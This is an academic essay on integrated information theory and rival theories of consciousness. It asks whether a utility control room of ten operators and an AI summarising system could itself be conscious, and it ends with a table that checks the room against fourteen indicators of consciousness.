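Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first put forward in 2004, offers a bridge principle that ignores how intelligently a system behaves. It holds that consciousness depends on how much the parts of a system constrain one another. A number called phi measures how much of this constraint would be lost if the system were divided. Because phi depends only on how parts affect one another, one could in principle calculate it for an operator's brain, for the AI system and for the whole control room, and compare the results.

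Most theories of consciousness start with the brain and ask how it produces experience. Tononi starts with experience and asks what a physical system would need in order to have it. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out the current version. They begin from the fact that experience exists, and add five properties, or axioms, that they think every conceivable experience has:

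- *Intrinsicality.* An experience exists for the one who has it.
- *Information.* It is specific, the way it is and not some other way.
- *Integration.* It is a single whole, which does not reduce to separate experiences.
- *Exclusion.* It is definite, with a certain content and neither less nor more.
- *Composition.* It has a structure, such as a body on a bed in a room.

Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, illustrate integration with the word "HONEYMOON" in the middle of a blank page. Someone who looks at it has a single experience of the whole word, not one experience of "HONEY" and another of "MOON".

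Each axiom has a matching postulate about physical systems. On this view, to exist physically is to have causes and effects, so a conscious system must have causes and effects within itself and as a whole. Albantakis and colleagues call the step from axioms to postulates an inference to a good explanation. Because it is not a proof, one could agree that experience is unified but doubt that this kind of physical unity explains it.

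### Two switches

A simple example is a machine with two switches, A and B, each of which is on or off. Once a second, both switches update, each copying the state the other was in. If the machine starts at random, with all four combinations equally likely, it takes 2 bits, or two yes-or-no answers, to say which state it is in.

If you know the present state of the whole machine, you can predict its next state exactly, so the whole carries 2 bits from one second to the next. A's next state is whatever B's state is now, so knowing A's present state alone doesn't help you predict its next one, and the same goes for B. The parts taken separately therefore carry no bits, which leaves 2 bits of integration.

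If each switch copies itself instead, the whole still carries 2 bits, but each switch carries 1 of them, so the integration is 0. In a third case, which is useful for thinking about groups, B copies itself and A copies B.

| | Whole | A alone | B alone | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies the other | 2 bits | 0 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Each copies itself | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| A copies B, B copies itself | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

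In the last row, B affects A but A does not affect B, just as a printed bulletin affects its reader but not the reverse. List borrows a slightly different simplified measure from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It is calculated by setting one half of the system at random, finding how uncertain the other half's next state becomes, doing the same in the other direction and adding the results. This measure also gives 2 bits for the first machine and 0 for the second, but it gives 1 bit for the third. The theory's current formulas are more elaborate than either method, and they give 0 whenever influence between two parts runs only one way.

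Two switches can be divided in only one way, but a larger system can be divided in many, and the theory requires a search for the cut that does the least damage, known as the minimum partition. If we count each operator and the AI system as one unit, there are 1,023 ways to divide the control room into two groups, and divisions into three or more groups also count. For each division, we would replace the influences across the cut with random noise and see how much less the room then determined about its own past and future. The minimum partition is the division with the smallest loss, after an adjustment for the number of connections the cut affects. The 2023 version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* explains that without this adjustment, the search could cut off single units and miss a weak connection between two large, tightly connected halves. A system with such a weak connection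 has little integration, however tightly connected each half is.

### Why a record of behaviour is not enough

Suppose both switches start on. They will stay on forever, whether each copies the other or itself. The two machines therefore leave identical records, but the one whose switches copy each other has 2 bits of integration and the other has none. To tell them apart, you would have to turn one switch off by hand and see which switch was off a second later.

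The theory therefore starts from a causal model. Albantakis and colleagues describe a system by a table that gives, for every state one could put it into, the probability of each possible next state. Eleven units that are each on or off have 2,048 states, so even this crude model of the control room would need 2,048 experiments, most of them putting the room into states it has never been in. All these states count equally, however rare they are in practice.

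A part of a system can therefore matter even when it is inactive. Tononi and Koch predict that a silent neuron contributes to experience as long as it could have fired, but not if a drug has disabled it. Likewise, a log of every message in the control room would not determine the room's phi, because it would not show whether two operators who always reach for the telephone together are watching each other or responding to the same alarm. Estimates of phi from recordings of groups have the same limitation.

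### Only the maximum counts

Many overlapping systems can have some integration. Examples are your brain, your brain without one of its neurons, and you and a friend in conversation. Under the exclusion postulate, only the system with the most integration is conscious, and the systems that overlap with it are not.

Albantakis and colleagues work through a case with three units. All three together have an integration of 0.13, but two of them have 0.17 without the third, and one of those two has 0.06 alone. Under the theory, the pair is very slightly conscious, and the trio and the single unit are not. One then sets the pair aside and looks for the next maximum of integration in what is left. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, compare the result to a tiling of space, in which every bit of matter belongs to exactly one conscious system at a time, though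 nearly all of these systems are so simple that there is almost nothing to their experience.

The search also covers what counts as a unit and how long a step lasts. One could describe the control room neuron by neuron and millisecond by millisecond, or operator by operator and minute by minute. Only the description that gives the highest value counts. The room's slowness therefore does not automatically exclude it, but its value would have to be higher than that of any brain inside it.

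Tononi and Koch are confident that a group of interacting people would not have an experience of its own. When two people talk, they affect each other, so the pair has a phi above zero. But each brain has a far higher phi than the pair, so each person has an experience and the pair does not. They extend this reasoning to the population of the United States, and support it with a diagram in which five small systems, each with a phi of 0.19, interact to form a larger system with a phi of only 0.03. On this view, the control room had no experience of its own on the night of the failure, whatever its functional awareness.

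The same postulate implies that denser connections could merge separate minds into one. Tononi and Koch describe the reverse case in a single brain, where about 200 million fibres join the two hemispheres. They predict that if the traffic through these fibres fell gradually, at some point a minimal further reduction would split one mind into two, because the phi of the whole brain would have dropped below that of each hemisphere. By the same reasoning, if engineers linked two operators' brains with more and more fibres, there would be two minds until one additional fibre merged them.

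The two operators would never have their own experiences and a shared one at the same time. Integrated information theory therefore rules out the kind of group experience that Schwitzgebel attributes to the United States, which exists alongside the members' own. A group can become conscious only if it is more integrated than any of its members, and the members then stop being separate subjects. Experiments on linked brains fall far short of that level of integration because they send very little information from one person to another.

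### The election

Schwitzgebel thinks the postulate has an absurd consequence. If a huge election with many ballot measures were organised so that the voters formed a system more highly integrated than a human brain, every voter would lose consciousness. This would happen at an exact point, because one number either exceeds another or does not. A single postal ballot could therefore end the experience of every voter, and nobody would notice, because the voters would go on talking and behaving as before.

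An ordinary election could not do this, because votes go in and a result comes out, so most of the influence runs one way, as in the third machine above. Adding voters would not necessarily increase integration either. As Albantakis and colleagues explain, a larger system can do more to determine its own states, but it also spreads its influence over more possibilities, which counts against integration. Schwitzgebel's case needs results that repeatedly flow back to the voters and change, in great detail, what they do next. He can stipulate that, and the theory would then have the consequence he describes.

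The consequence seems worse than the sudden split between hemispheres that Tononi and Koch accept. A split changes the brain whose experience changes, whereas in the election most of the voters' brains are exactly as they were before the last ballot arrived. Barrett and colleagues discuss a related complaint by the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch, who argues that if a brain's consciousness depends on what surrounds it, experience is not intrinsic. They reply that intrinsicality means only that an experience does not depend on any outside observer's point of view. This reply removes the contradiction but does not make the voters' sudden loss any less strange.

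Schwitzgebel also doubts the reasons for the postulate. Tononi appeals to Occam's razor and to the absurdity of a further mind arising from two people's conversation. But he accepts that a light sensor with one bit of memory has a flicker of experience, so it is hard to see why he should reject a flicker in the conversation. *What it might be like to be a group agent* adds an objection to the step from axiom to postulate. Even if each experience has definite limits, it does not follow that only one subject can exist in a given place, because the group's experience might have limits just as definite as those of its members. This objection seems right. I can tell by introspection that my experience contains certain things and not others, but not whether my brain is also part of some larger subject. Barrett and colleagues themselves single out exclusion as the one axiom that is not obvious from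 introspection, although they find it reasonable.

Without the exclusion postulate, however, your brain minus one neuron would also be conscious, as would your brain minus any other neuron, and your head would contain an astronomical number of almost identical minds. Defenders of group consciousness rarely mention this problem. Those who rely on phi need a rule that excludes these extra minds but still allows the group to be conscious.

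### List's three reasons

List also has an argument for readers who reject exclusion. He thinks phi is low in a typical group agent, whatever its value in the members, because one can divide such a group without losing much. He gives three reasons, and Max Kramer replies to each in *What it might be like to be a group agent*.

List first observes that firms and states consist of departments that are each more tightly connected internally than to one another. Kramer agrees that the publicity department of a large company may not care what the personnel department is doing, but he thinks this depends on the activity. Players on a football team must constantly adjust to one another to move the ball up the field. Even in a company, a decision by the company as a whole may draw on every department, much as a brain combines the work of circuits that can detect lines by themselves.

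But this reply changes what phi measures. Kramer counts only the information that bears on the group's task, whereas in the theory phi covers all the ways the parts of a physical system affect one another. List complains that Schwitzgebel uses "integration" in an everyday sense, in which the United States is obviously integrated, and the same complaint applies to Kramer. A simplified description of a football team, with a few states for each player, might show a good deal of integration. But under the theory, we can use that description only if it gives a higher value than the alternatives, whether or not it suits the team's purposes.

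List's second reason is that a group's central decision-makers do not depend very much on one another. If a random process replaced some members of a board, he argues, the rest would carry on in a more or less orderly way. Kramer answers with the example of two tennis players. If one started moving at random, the other would have to cover the whole court and would play quite differently. Kramer also doubts that a board would cope as well as List supposes.

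Kramer has the stronger argument, because a group's robustness is weak evidence that its phi is low. List's own measure captures how uncertain one half's next state becomes when the other half is random, not whether the group still gets its work done. A good board might survive an erratic director because everyone else reacts to whatever he does, in which case their behaviour depends heavily on his.

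The third and most important reason, which is close to the objection Chalmers suggested, is that individuals do most of the information processing in a group, and the connections between them contribute only moderately. Kramer replies that long-term partners often divide up what they have to remember, and that in a brainstorming session much depends on how one person's idea sets off another's. The people who assembled radios better after training together are a similar case. These examples show that connections between people can decide whether a group succeeds, but not that the connections carry much information compared with what goes on inside a head. A few words may be enough to change a colleague's mind, but they carry far less information than passes between the two halves of her brain. Phi depends on where a system is easiest to cut, and the control room is easiest to cut between one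 person and the next.

List concludes that a group agent's phi is above zero but far below that of a rat or a mouse, though he allows that some science-fiction group might have a higher phi. His argument requires only that high phi is necessary for rich experience. This helps him because Aaronson has shown that some very simple systems have high phi. One is a grid of logic gates, all switched off, whose phi grows without limit as the grid gets larger. Barrett and colleagues reply that such a grid would have at most an unchanging experience of empty space, so high phi need not mean a rich mental life. Anyone who still cannot believe that such a grid is conscious can accept List's argument and deny that high phi is sufficient for consciousness.

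### Whether AI systems change the picture

List was writing in 2015 about firms, courts and states. The control room's AI system seems to weaken all three of his reasons. The departments are no longer self-contained, because a note from a road crew can change what the customer desk sees within seconds. Random summaries from the AI system would confuse the operators. And much of the room's information processing now happens outside people.

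But the room is still easy to divide with the AI system in place. Each operator connects to the rest of the room through a screen, a keyboard and a voice, and severing those cuts the operator off. Ten people joined to a hub by ten thin links are easy to separate, like two tightly knit halves joined by a bridge. To raise the room's phi substantially, the AI system would have to make the links carry more information, but a summary makes them carry less, since its purpose is to let people read less.

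Tononi and Koch argue that to assess a computer running an AI system, one must analyse its physical components, such as its transistors, and not the program it runs. A simulation of a giant star does not bend space around the computer, and a simulated brain likewise would not have the brain's integration. They suspect that a digital computer would divide into a great many tiny systems with very low phi. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives as their reason that each transistor's next state depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) also points to the modular design of computers, but allows that a silicon brain whose causal structure closely resembled a natural brain's would be conscious.

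If they are right, the merging that makes the AI system so useful is a property of its software and adds little to the room's phi. The system might even lower phi, because operators who used to call out to one another now read the summary, which replaces a direct connection between two brains with one that passes through a machine in fragments. Two control rooms could also behave identically but differ greatly in phi if one used ordinary chips and the other used densely interconnected hardware.

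An AI system can also lack integration for the simpler reason that it is a feed-forward network, in which each layer passes its results to the next and nothing comes back. According to Tononi and Koch, such a network has a phi of exactly zero, however well it recognises faces or reads postcodes. A feed-forward program that only sorted reports could be part of a conscious room only if its output eventually changed its input. This happens in the control room because the operators correct the program.

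The claim about computers is still a suspicion that no calculation supports. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) mentions that David Chalmers publicly asked why the theory rules out consciousness in computers of standard design. The answer matters for large coupled systems because a data centre has far more components than a brain, so anyone who expects it to have low phi is relying entirely on how its designers connected them.

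### What anyone has measured

Nobody has calculated phi for a brain, a computer or a group. Barrett and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to the theory, say that researchers have computed it only for toy systems of a few simple units, and that it does not yet have a definite value for real systems. The formulas require the probability of each next state given only the present state. In most workable descriptions of a brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones, so the formulas give no single answer. The same problem arises in the control room, where an operator's next action may depend on a message she read ten minutes ago that has left no trace on her desk.

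The comparisons above by Tononi and Koch, List, and Schwitzgebel are therefore all judgements about wiring. Some are still fairly safe. If phi can be repaired at all, it is hard to see how ten people who talk and type could have a higher phi than one human cortex. A judgement about a data centre, or about people with implants, would be much less safe.

The best evidence for the theory comes from a measure it inspired. Researchers send a magnetic pulse through a person's skull and record the brain's electrical response. The response spreads widely and varies from place to place when the person is awake, but stays local or looks the same everywhere in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. An index based on this difference helps doctors assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues stress that the index is a proxy for phi and not an approximation of it, just as a country's economic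 output is a proxy for its standard of living. They add that the findings fit other theories about equally well. The findings support a weak version of the theory, in which integration accompanies consciousness in human brains. They do not support the strong version, in which the two are identical everywhere, and only the strong version has implications for groups.

### The adversarial test

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the most ambitious test of integrated information theory so far. It tested the theory against a rival, global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the design, the predictions and what would count as failure,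 and researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and many appeared in different orientations. The participants had to spot a few targets, which allowed the researchers to separate the effects of seeing a picture from those of having to respond to it. They scanned 120 of the participants with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

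The two theories disagree about where in the brain consciousness arises. Supporters of integrated information theory expect phi to be highest at the back of the cortex, while workspace theorists emphasise the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

| | Integrated information theory predicted | Global workspace theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds information about the picture | The back of the cortex, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex | The prefrontal cortex too | Category in both places; orientation reliably only at the back |
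| Activity while the picture stays in view | Lasts as long as the picture, at the back | Brief prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and disappears | Some lasting activity at the back; a prefrontal burst at the start but not at the end |
| Which areas become synchronised | Areas at the back, throughout | The prefrontal cortex and areas for faces or objects, briefly | Neither pattern on the agreed measure |

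Integrated information theory did better on the first two predictions than on the third. At the back of the cortex, 25 of 657 electrodes tracked how long the picture lasted, whereas none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. But the information about a face's orientation faded after half a second, even though the face was still in view. The absence of the predicted synchronisation is a more serious problem, because the theory ties experience to how brain areas affect one another. The synchronisation may have been missed because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Using a second measure that they had not specified in advance, the researchers found brief prefrontal connections of the kind that workspace theorists expected.

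Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. A later review, *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, interprets the study as showing that neither theory's central prediction fully held up. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for further tests on monkeys and mice. The study settles very little about the control room. It tested where in the brain each theory locates consciousness, and, as Ferrante and colleagues point out, a theorist could revise the location and keep the mathematics. None of the three predictions involved calculating phi or depended on the exclusion postulate.

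### Whether the theory is testable

Whether the theory counts as science has been in dispute, most recently in a published exchange in 2025. Barrett and colleagues report that a group of critics calling itself "IIT-Concerned" objects that the theory implies panpsychism and could lead people to attribute moral rights far too widely. Barrett and colleagues accept that it implies a mild form of panpsychism, but they do not think this refutes it, since every account of consciousness seems implausible in some respect. They suggest using the term "proto-consciousness" for very simple systems, which might also ease the concern about rights.

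Another objection, known as the unfolding argument, starts from a point that Tononi and Koch concede. Any network with feedback has a feed-forward equivalent that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, at least over a limited time. The feedback network may have a high phi while its equivalent has a phi of zero. But because their outputs are the same, the two systems give the same reports about their experiences, so no experiment that relies on reports could show that one is conscious and the other is not.

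Tononi and Koch's answer is to test the theory first where we trust the reports, in healthy people who fall asleep, dream or go under anaesthesia, and then to extend it step by step to patients, animals and machines. They admit that a direct test of some of its implications is hard even to imagine at present. The strategy is reasonable, and physicists study the insides of stars in a similar way. But it works best when the new cases resemble the old ones, and a room full of people is very unlike a sleeping brain. The exclusion postulate makes testing even harder, because voters who had lost their separate experiences to the electorate would still report having them.

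Gradually separating the hemispheres of a person's brain would be a better test. Tononi and Koch predict that the mind would split suddenly. If it instead divided gradually, with a long period in which it was neither clearly one mind nor clearly two, that would be evidence against their prediction and against the rule they use to deny that groups have experience.

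## What other theories of consciousness would require of a group

Integrated information theory counts against the control room being conscious because its members are so weakly connected. On most rival theories, consciousness depends on what a system does with its information, which makes the room a better candidate. The room is a poor candidate on a few other theories, where consciousness depends on living tissue or very fast signals.

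### A display as a workspace

Global workspace theory, the other theory in the adversarial test, comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars. He pictured the mind as a collection of specialised modules that work in parallel and share information through a workspace too small to hold everything they produce. Contents compete for a place in the workspace, and those that win are sent to all the modules and are conscious. For example, someone planning a dinner party looks in the fridge, remembers who dislikes fish and imagines how a dish would taste, while the workspace holds the goal and passes queries and results between the modules.

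*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long et al., 2023) divides the theory into four conditions of increasing strength. The first requires specialised systems that can work in parallel. The control room easily meets it, since one operator follows the pressure readings while another talks to customers and the AI system sorts reports.

The second condition is a bottleneck, with a mechanism that selects what gets through. Whether the room has one depends on its display. Suppose the display has space for twelve lines, and the AI system chooses them from several hundred reports. A report of a burst main would then displace a complaint about cloudy water. But if the display scrolls without end, or each operator has a personal page, the reports don't have to compete for space. Oddly, the theory therefore implies that a bigger screen could make the room a worse candidate for consciousness.

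The third condition is broadcast to every module, including those that take in information from outside. The summary must reach the customer desk as well as the dispatcher, and affect what the person there asks the next caller. Everyone in the room can see the display, but three operators may read a new line immediately while the other seven finish what they are doing. Stanislas Dehaene and other neuroscientists developed a version of the theory in which information enters the workspace in a sudden, all-or-nothing event called ignition. Butlin and colleagues point out that it is unclear even for brains whether selection for the workspace or uptake by the modules makes a state conscious. If selection does, the room meets the condition as soon as the line appears, but if uptake does, the room meets it gradually and nothing in it corresponds to ignition.

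Finally, what the system selects next must depend on its present state, so that it can query its modules one after another. On the night of the failure, low pressure in the north made the power cut relevant, and the power cut made the missing generator relevant. An AI system would meet this condition if it chose reports based on what was already on the display. A system that gave every report a fixed urgency score would fail the condition, and would probably have left the generator note in the queue.

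A well-designed control room could therefore meet all four conditions, at least roughly. Each operator also has a workspace, but this does not disqualify the room because the theory has no exclusion postulate. The operators' private conversations are a greater difficulty because they let information bypass the display, and nobody has settled what the theory implies for a system with several overlapping workspaces.

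List accepts that a group could have a global workspace. He doubts that this would give it experiences, because global workspace theory states conditions for access consciousness and then stipulates that they are also conditions for phenomenal consciousness. Some defenders of the theory reply that access and phenomenal consciousness may be the same property described in two ways.

The evidence for the theory does little to support that reply for groups. It comes from comparing brains that notice a stimulus with brains that miss it. In one experiment, monkeys moved their eyes to one place if they saw a faint stimulus and to another if they did not. Late activity in the prefrontal cortex was also present when a monkey signalled a stimulus that wasn't there, so it seemed to follow what the monkey experienced rather than what was in front of it. Comparing nights when the control room notices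 a failure with nights when it misses one would tell us about functional awareness, but nobody has a separate reason to think that the room has an experience only on the nights when it notices.

### A group that represents its own states

According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if its subject represents itself as being in that state. Seeing a red apple involves a first-order representation of the apple, while believing that one sees a red apple involves a higher-order representation of the seeing. The line "Northern station has failed" on the display is first-order. "We think the northern station has failed, but only one source says so" is higher-order, because it describes the group's own view and the grounds for it.

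An operator's private doubt about the summary becomes the room's representation only if it enters the record and affects what the room does. List sees no barrier to organising a group in this way, and Schwitzgebel mentions that the Pentagon monitors its own actions as well as the army's. But Schwitzgebel complains that most higher-order theorists say too little about first-order states for anyone to tell whether a country has them. List's main objection is that higher-order theories exclude too much. It is doubtful whether even chimpanzees have thoughts about their own experiences, yet most people believe that many simpler animals are conscious.

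A newer version, perceptual reality monitoring theory, requires less reflection. Activity in the visual system can come from an object, from imagination or from random noise. On this theory, an automatic mechanism distinguishes these sources, and a perception is conscious when the mechanism labels it as reliable. The control room must make similar distinctions, because a low reading may come from a burst pipe, a faulty sensor, the AI system's forecast or a training drill, and mistaking a drill for a burst would send crews to the wrong place. If the AI system marks every item as confirmed, doubtful, forecast or drill, it does much of what the theory requires.

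The theory has two further requirements that the room may not meet. The label must strongly influence belief, just as two lines in a well-known illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them, but operators can dismiss a "confirmed" label. The system must also have a *quality space*, an implicit grasp of how similar its perceptions are to one another. To experience the red of a tulip, one must in some sense register that it is closer to the red of an apple than to the green of a leaf. The AI system's neural network probably contains something like this, but it passes only words and three or four alarm colours to the room.

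An experiment by the higher-order theorists Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham also bears on how to study groups. They showed people shapes followed by a second image that made the shapes hard to see. They found two conditions in which people identified the shapes equally well but differed in how often they said they had seen them rather than guessed. If this was a difference in experience, performance is a poor guide to consciousness even in one person, and a group's success at its tasks would be weak evidence that it had experiences.

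Attention schema theory, developed by the neuroscientist Michael Graziano, concerns a different kind of self-representation, the brain's simplified model of its own attention. The theory holds that the brain uses this model to control attention, much as it uses a model of the body to control the limbs. Our experience depends on what the model represents us as attending to. Because the model leaves out how attention works, our relation to the things we notice seems direct and mysterious.

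The control room's attention consists of what the AI system puts on the display and what the operators are working on. A list of who is handling which incident represents that attention, but Butlin and colleagues ask for a model that also predicts and helps to control it. The room would have such a model if its software forecast that sending two more people to the northern failure would leave the customer desk unwatched for twenty minutes, and moved someone there in advance. Few people would expect adding this scheduling software to make the room conscious. Graziano's theory is also meant mainly to explain why we *believe* we have mysterious inner experiences, and the control room has no such belief. If its AI system wrote that the room felt anxious, the most likely source would be the human writing it learned from.

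### Living bodies

*Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defines biological naturalism as the view that consciousness needs an organic, living substrate. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* suggests that life might matter because metabolism, the regulation of the body and the sensing of its internal state continuously influence a living organism, and a simulation of these processes is not physically the same as the real ones. But the paper adds that this difference alone does not show that biology is necessary, since the simulation may perform a similar function.

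Taken literally, the requirement of a living substrate does not exclude the control room, because ten of its members are alive. Strangely, this would make the room a better candidate for consciousness than its AI system. To exclude the room, a biological naturalist has to say that the system as a whole must be alive, which in practice means that it must keep itself going. The room does not do this. Its operators bring their own food, someone else pays for the electricity, and if the room regulates the city's water badly, the city runs short while the room keeps operating as before.

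Schwitzgebel gives two replies to the view that only living organisms can be conscious. The first is that nations may be organisms, since they feed their members, defend themselves, maintain stable internal conditions and even reproduce by splitting, as when the United States separated from Great Britain. This argument works much better for a nation than for a room. His second reply is that androids, gods and brains in vats might be conscious without being organisms, and that people who gave up reproduction would not lose consciousness as a result. The point about reproduction is convincing, but it leaves open whether self-maintenance matters to consciousness. The android example will persuade only readers who already doubt biological naturalism.

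Other theories specify a process in the brain. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that consciousness is associated with neurons firing in synchrony, around forty times a second. According to List, such a principle either does not apply to groups or excludes them without explaining why. Synchrony also cannot be sufficient for consciousness, because neural activity is intense and synchronous during a generalised epileptic seizure, yet the patient is unconscious.

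What recurrent processing theory requires of a group depends on how the theory is interpreted. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that we see something consciously when signals return from later visual areas to earlier ones and produce an organised scene. If any such feedback is enough, the room meets the requirement, because the summary affects how operators interpret the next report. But Lamme has also suggested that feedback matters because of the particular chemistry it sets off in neurons, in which case messages between desks are irrelevant. The theory may also be only about vision, in which case it has no implications for control rooms.

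### Clark's argument from speed

Clark and Chalmers had earlier argued that tools such as notebooks can be part of a person's mind. In *Spreading the Joy?* (2009), Clark denies that the same is true of conscious experience. Things outside the head affect what we experience, but he thinks the machinery that produces the experience is probably all in the brain and central nervous system.

He thinks the strongest argument against his view starts from the way brain, body and world influence one another from moment to moment. The philosopher Alva Noë suggests that perhaps the only way to produce the exact taste of a wine is to roll it across the tongue. If some experiences need a sequence of brain states that can occur only during such an interaction, then the wine and the tongue might be part of the machinery that produces the experience.

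Clark does not think one can refute this by imagining a brain in a vat that has the same experience. An advanced enough vat could also replace the brain area that detects motion, and nobody would conclude that this area plays no part in ordinary motion perception. He also does not accept that whatever drives a process is part of it. A transmitter controls the picture on a television from moment to moment, but it isn't part of what produces the picture in the set.

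Clark uses an idea from the philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith to decide where the boundary lies. Bodies have mass, so they respond slowly and act as a *low-pass filter*, which lets slow changes through and blocks fast ones. A wall does the same to music, which is why one hears the bass from next door but not the treble. If experience requires groups of neurons to synchronise within thousandths of a second, perhaps to bind colour, shape and sound together, nothing on the far side of the filter could take part in that. The wine would then cause the taste without being part of the machinery that produces it.

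If Clark is right, communication in the control room is far too slow for group consciousness. The operators influence one another by speaking, typing and reading, which takes seconds. The AI system's processors are fast enough, but every message between them and an operator has to pass through the operator's muscles or sense organs.

Some of the aliens Schwitzgebel uses to challenge this requirement are the size of planets, and their thoughts take hours to cross from one part to another. He also imagines people, outwardly just like us, who think one step at a time at enormous speed. We would hardly conclude that they felt nothing. This is a good objection to a universal rule, but Clark claims only that the restriction is a contingent fact about human beings. He limits it in a note to ordinary people "circa 2009", since a fast enough connection to the brain might extend the machinery of experience.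 His argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that the display is part of any operator's consciousness, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a slow system could have experiences of its own.

### Chalmers's later argument

In *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, Vold argues that the appeal to speed and bandwidth is not well grounded and would not survive foreseeable advances in technology. Chalmers had suggested the bandwidth explanation himself, but in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness* he is inclined to agree with her. An enormous amount of information reaches the eye from surrounding objects, and it is greatly reduced only afterwards, in the eye and brain.

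He now thinks that conscious information has to be directly available for the control of reasoning and action. Words in a notebook are available only indirectly, because the information has to pass from the page to the eye, then to the visual cortex, and then to the parts of the brain that control what we do. Information can be indirectly available and still count as a belief, because even an ordinary belief that one isn't thinking about has to come to mind before it can guide action. Experience doesn't allow this extra step, so nothing that reaches us through perception can be part of its machinery.

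Chalmers makes an exception for a device that bypasses the senses. In Clark's example, a woman called Diva loses the ability to do division, and an external silicon circuit linked directly to her brain restores it. A circuit like this could in principle carry part of an experience. Chalmers does not consider his argument conclusive, because his opponents can deny that experience needs direct availability. He offers it to explain why nobody has found a convincing case of extended consciousness.

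The display is clearly not part of what produces the operators' experiences, because they read it with their eyes. But this argument is harder to apply to the room. If the room were a subject, its perception would begin where reports come in from the city, and the operators' eyes would be inside it, much as the optic nerve is inside a person. The summary might then count as directly available to the room. Chalmers does not try to argue that a path through someone else's perception and judgement can never be direct, which would be needed to rule this out.

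### A defence of extended consciousness

In *Attuning to the World* (2020), Michael Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein reject the boundary that Clark and Chalmers draw. They base their case on *phenomenal attunement*, the feeling of being at home in a familiar culture. People usually notice it only when it is missing. For example, the writer Eva Hoffman moved from Poland to Vancouver at thirteen, and after three nights she felt that she could not comprehend what was in front of her and did not really exist.

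Kirchhoff and Kiverstein describe attunement with a formula from information theory, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. They apply it to what a person expects and what the local practices actually produce. Suppose a new operator expects nine alarms in ten to be genuine, but in this control room only five in ten are. The divergence is

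0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

As she learns how the room works, the divergence falls towards zero and she begins to feel at home. We cannot calculate it from her brain alone, because it also depends on the room. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein conclude that her experience is not in her brain alone either.

An obvious objection is that culture only causes the brain states that constitute the experience. They answer that this assumes a kind of constitution that fits statues better than minds. Bronze constitutes a statue at every instant, but an experience is a process, and what constitutes a process may be spread over time. On their view, the brain never learns enough to produce the feeling of being at home without the surrounding practices.

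Kirchhoff and Kiverstein are probably right that an instantaneous snapshot leaves something out, but the formula does not establish their conclusion. A thermometer's error also depends on the temperature outside it, although all of its mercury is inside the glass. And an operator whose expectations are badly mistaken may feel entirely at ease until the first false alarm, which suggests that the feeling depends on the mismatch she has *detected*. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein would say that detection is an active exchange with her surroundings, which returns the argument to whether the exchange produces the experience or only drives it. Facchin and Negro (2020), in *Predictive processing and extended consciousness*, make a similar complaint about Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's earlier book, which they say relies on the argument that Clark had tried to answer. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2023), in *Commentary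 on “Predictive Processing and Extended Consciousness”*, reply that none of the challenges succeeds.

Even if defenders of extended consciousness are right, the control room would not necessarily be conscious. Hoffman is the one who experiences culture shock, no matter how much of Vancouver is involved in producing the experience. Likewise, ten operators with extended consciousness would be ten subjects, with the display as a shared part of the machinery that produces their experiences. Showing that the control room is an eleventh subject would require a separate argument.

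### Fourteen indicators

Since nobody knows which theory is right, Butlin and colleagues, who include Schwitzgebel, drew on several of them to make a list of fourteen *indicators* for AI systems. They assume computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are necessary and sufficient for consciousness, and omit integrated information theory as incompatible with it. The list is not a test with a pass mark. The more indicators a system has, the more likely they think it is to be conscious. Here are the indicators, in simplified form, with a verdict on the control room:

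| Source | Indicator | Control room |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Input systems process information repeatedly, with feedback | Yes, if desks revise reports in light of the summary |
| | They produce organised, integrated perceptions | Unclear; a live map of the pipes might count |
| Global workspace | Specialised systems work in parallel | Yes |
| | A small workspace, with selection | Yes, with a twelve-line display |
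| | Broadcast to all the systems | Roughly; reading takes time |
| | Attention depends on the current state | Depends on how the AI system ranks reports |
| Higher-order theories | Perception is noisy or can come from within | Yes: faulty sensors, forecasts, drills |
| | Monitoring separates reliable perceptions from noise | Yes, if the AI system labels its items |
| | General beliefs guide action and follow the monitoring | Unclear; operators can ignore the labels |
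| | Sparse, smooth coding creates a quality space | Probably not |
| Attention schema | A predictive model of attention helps to control it | Only with software that forecasts workloads |
| Predictive processing | Input systems use predictive coding | Only if stations compare readings with forecasts and pass on the errors |
| Agency | The system learns from feedback and pursues goals | Yes, if it learns from past incidents |
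| Embodiment | It models how its actions change its inputs, and uses the model | Yes, if it can tell a leak from a valve it opened |

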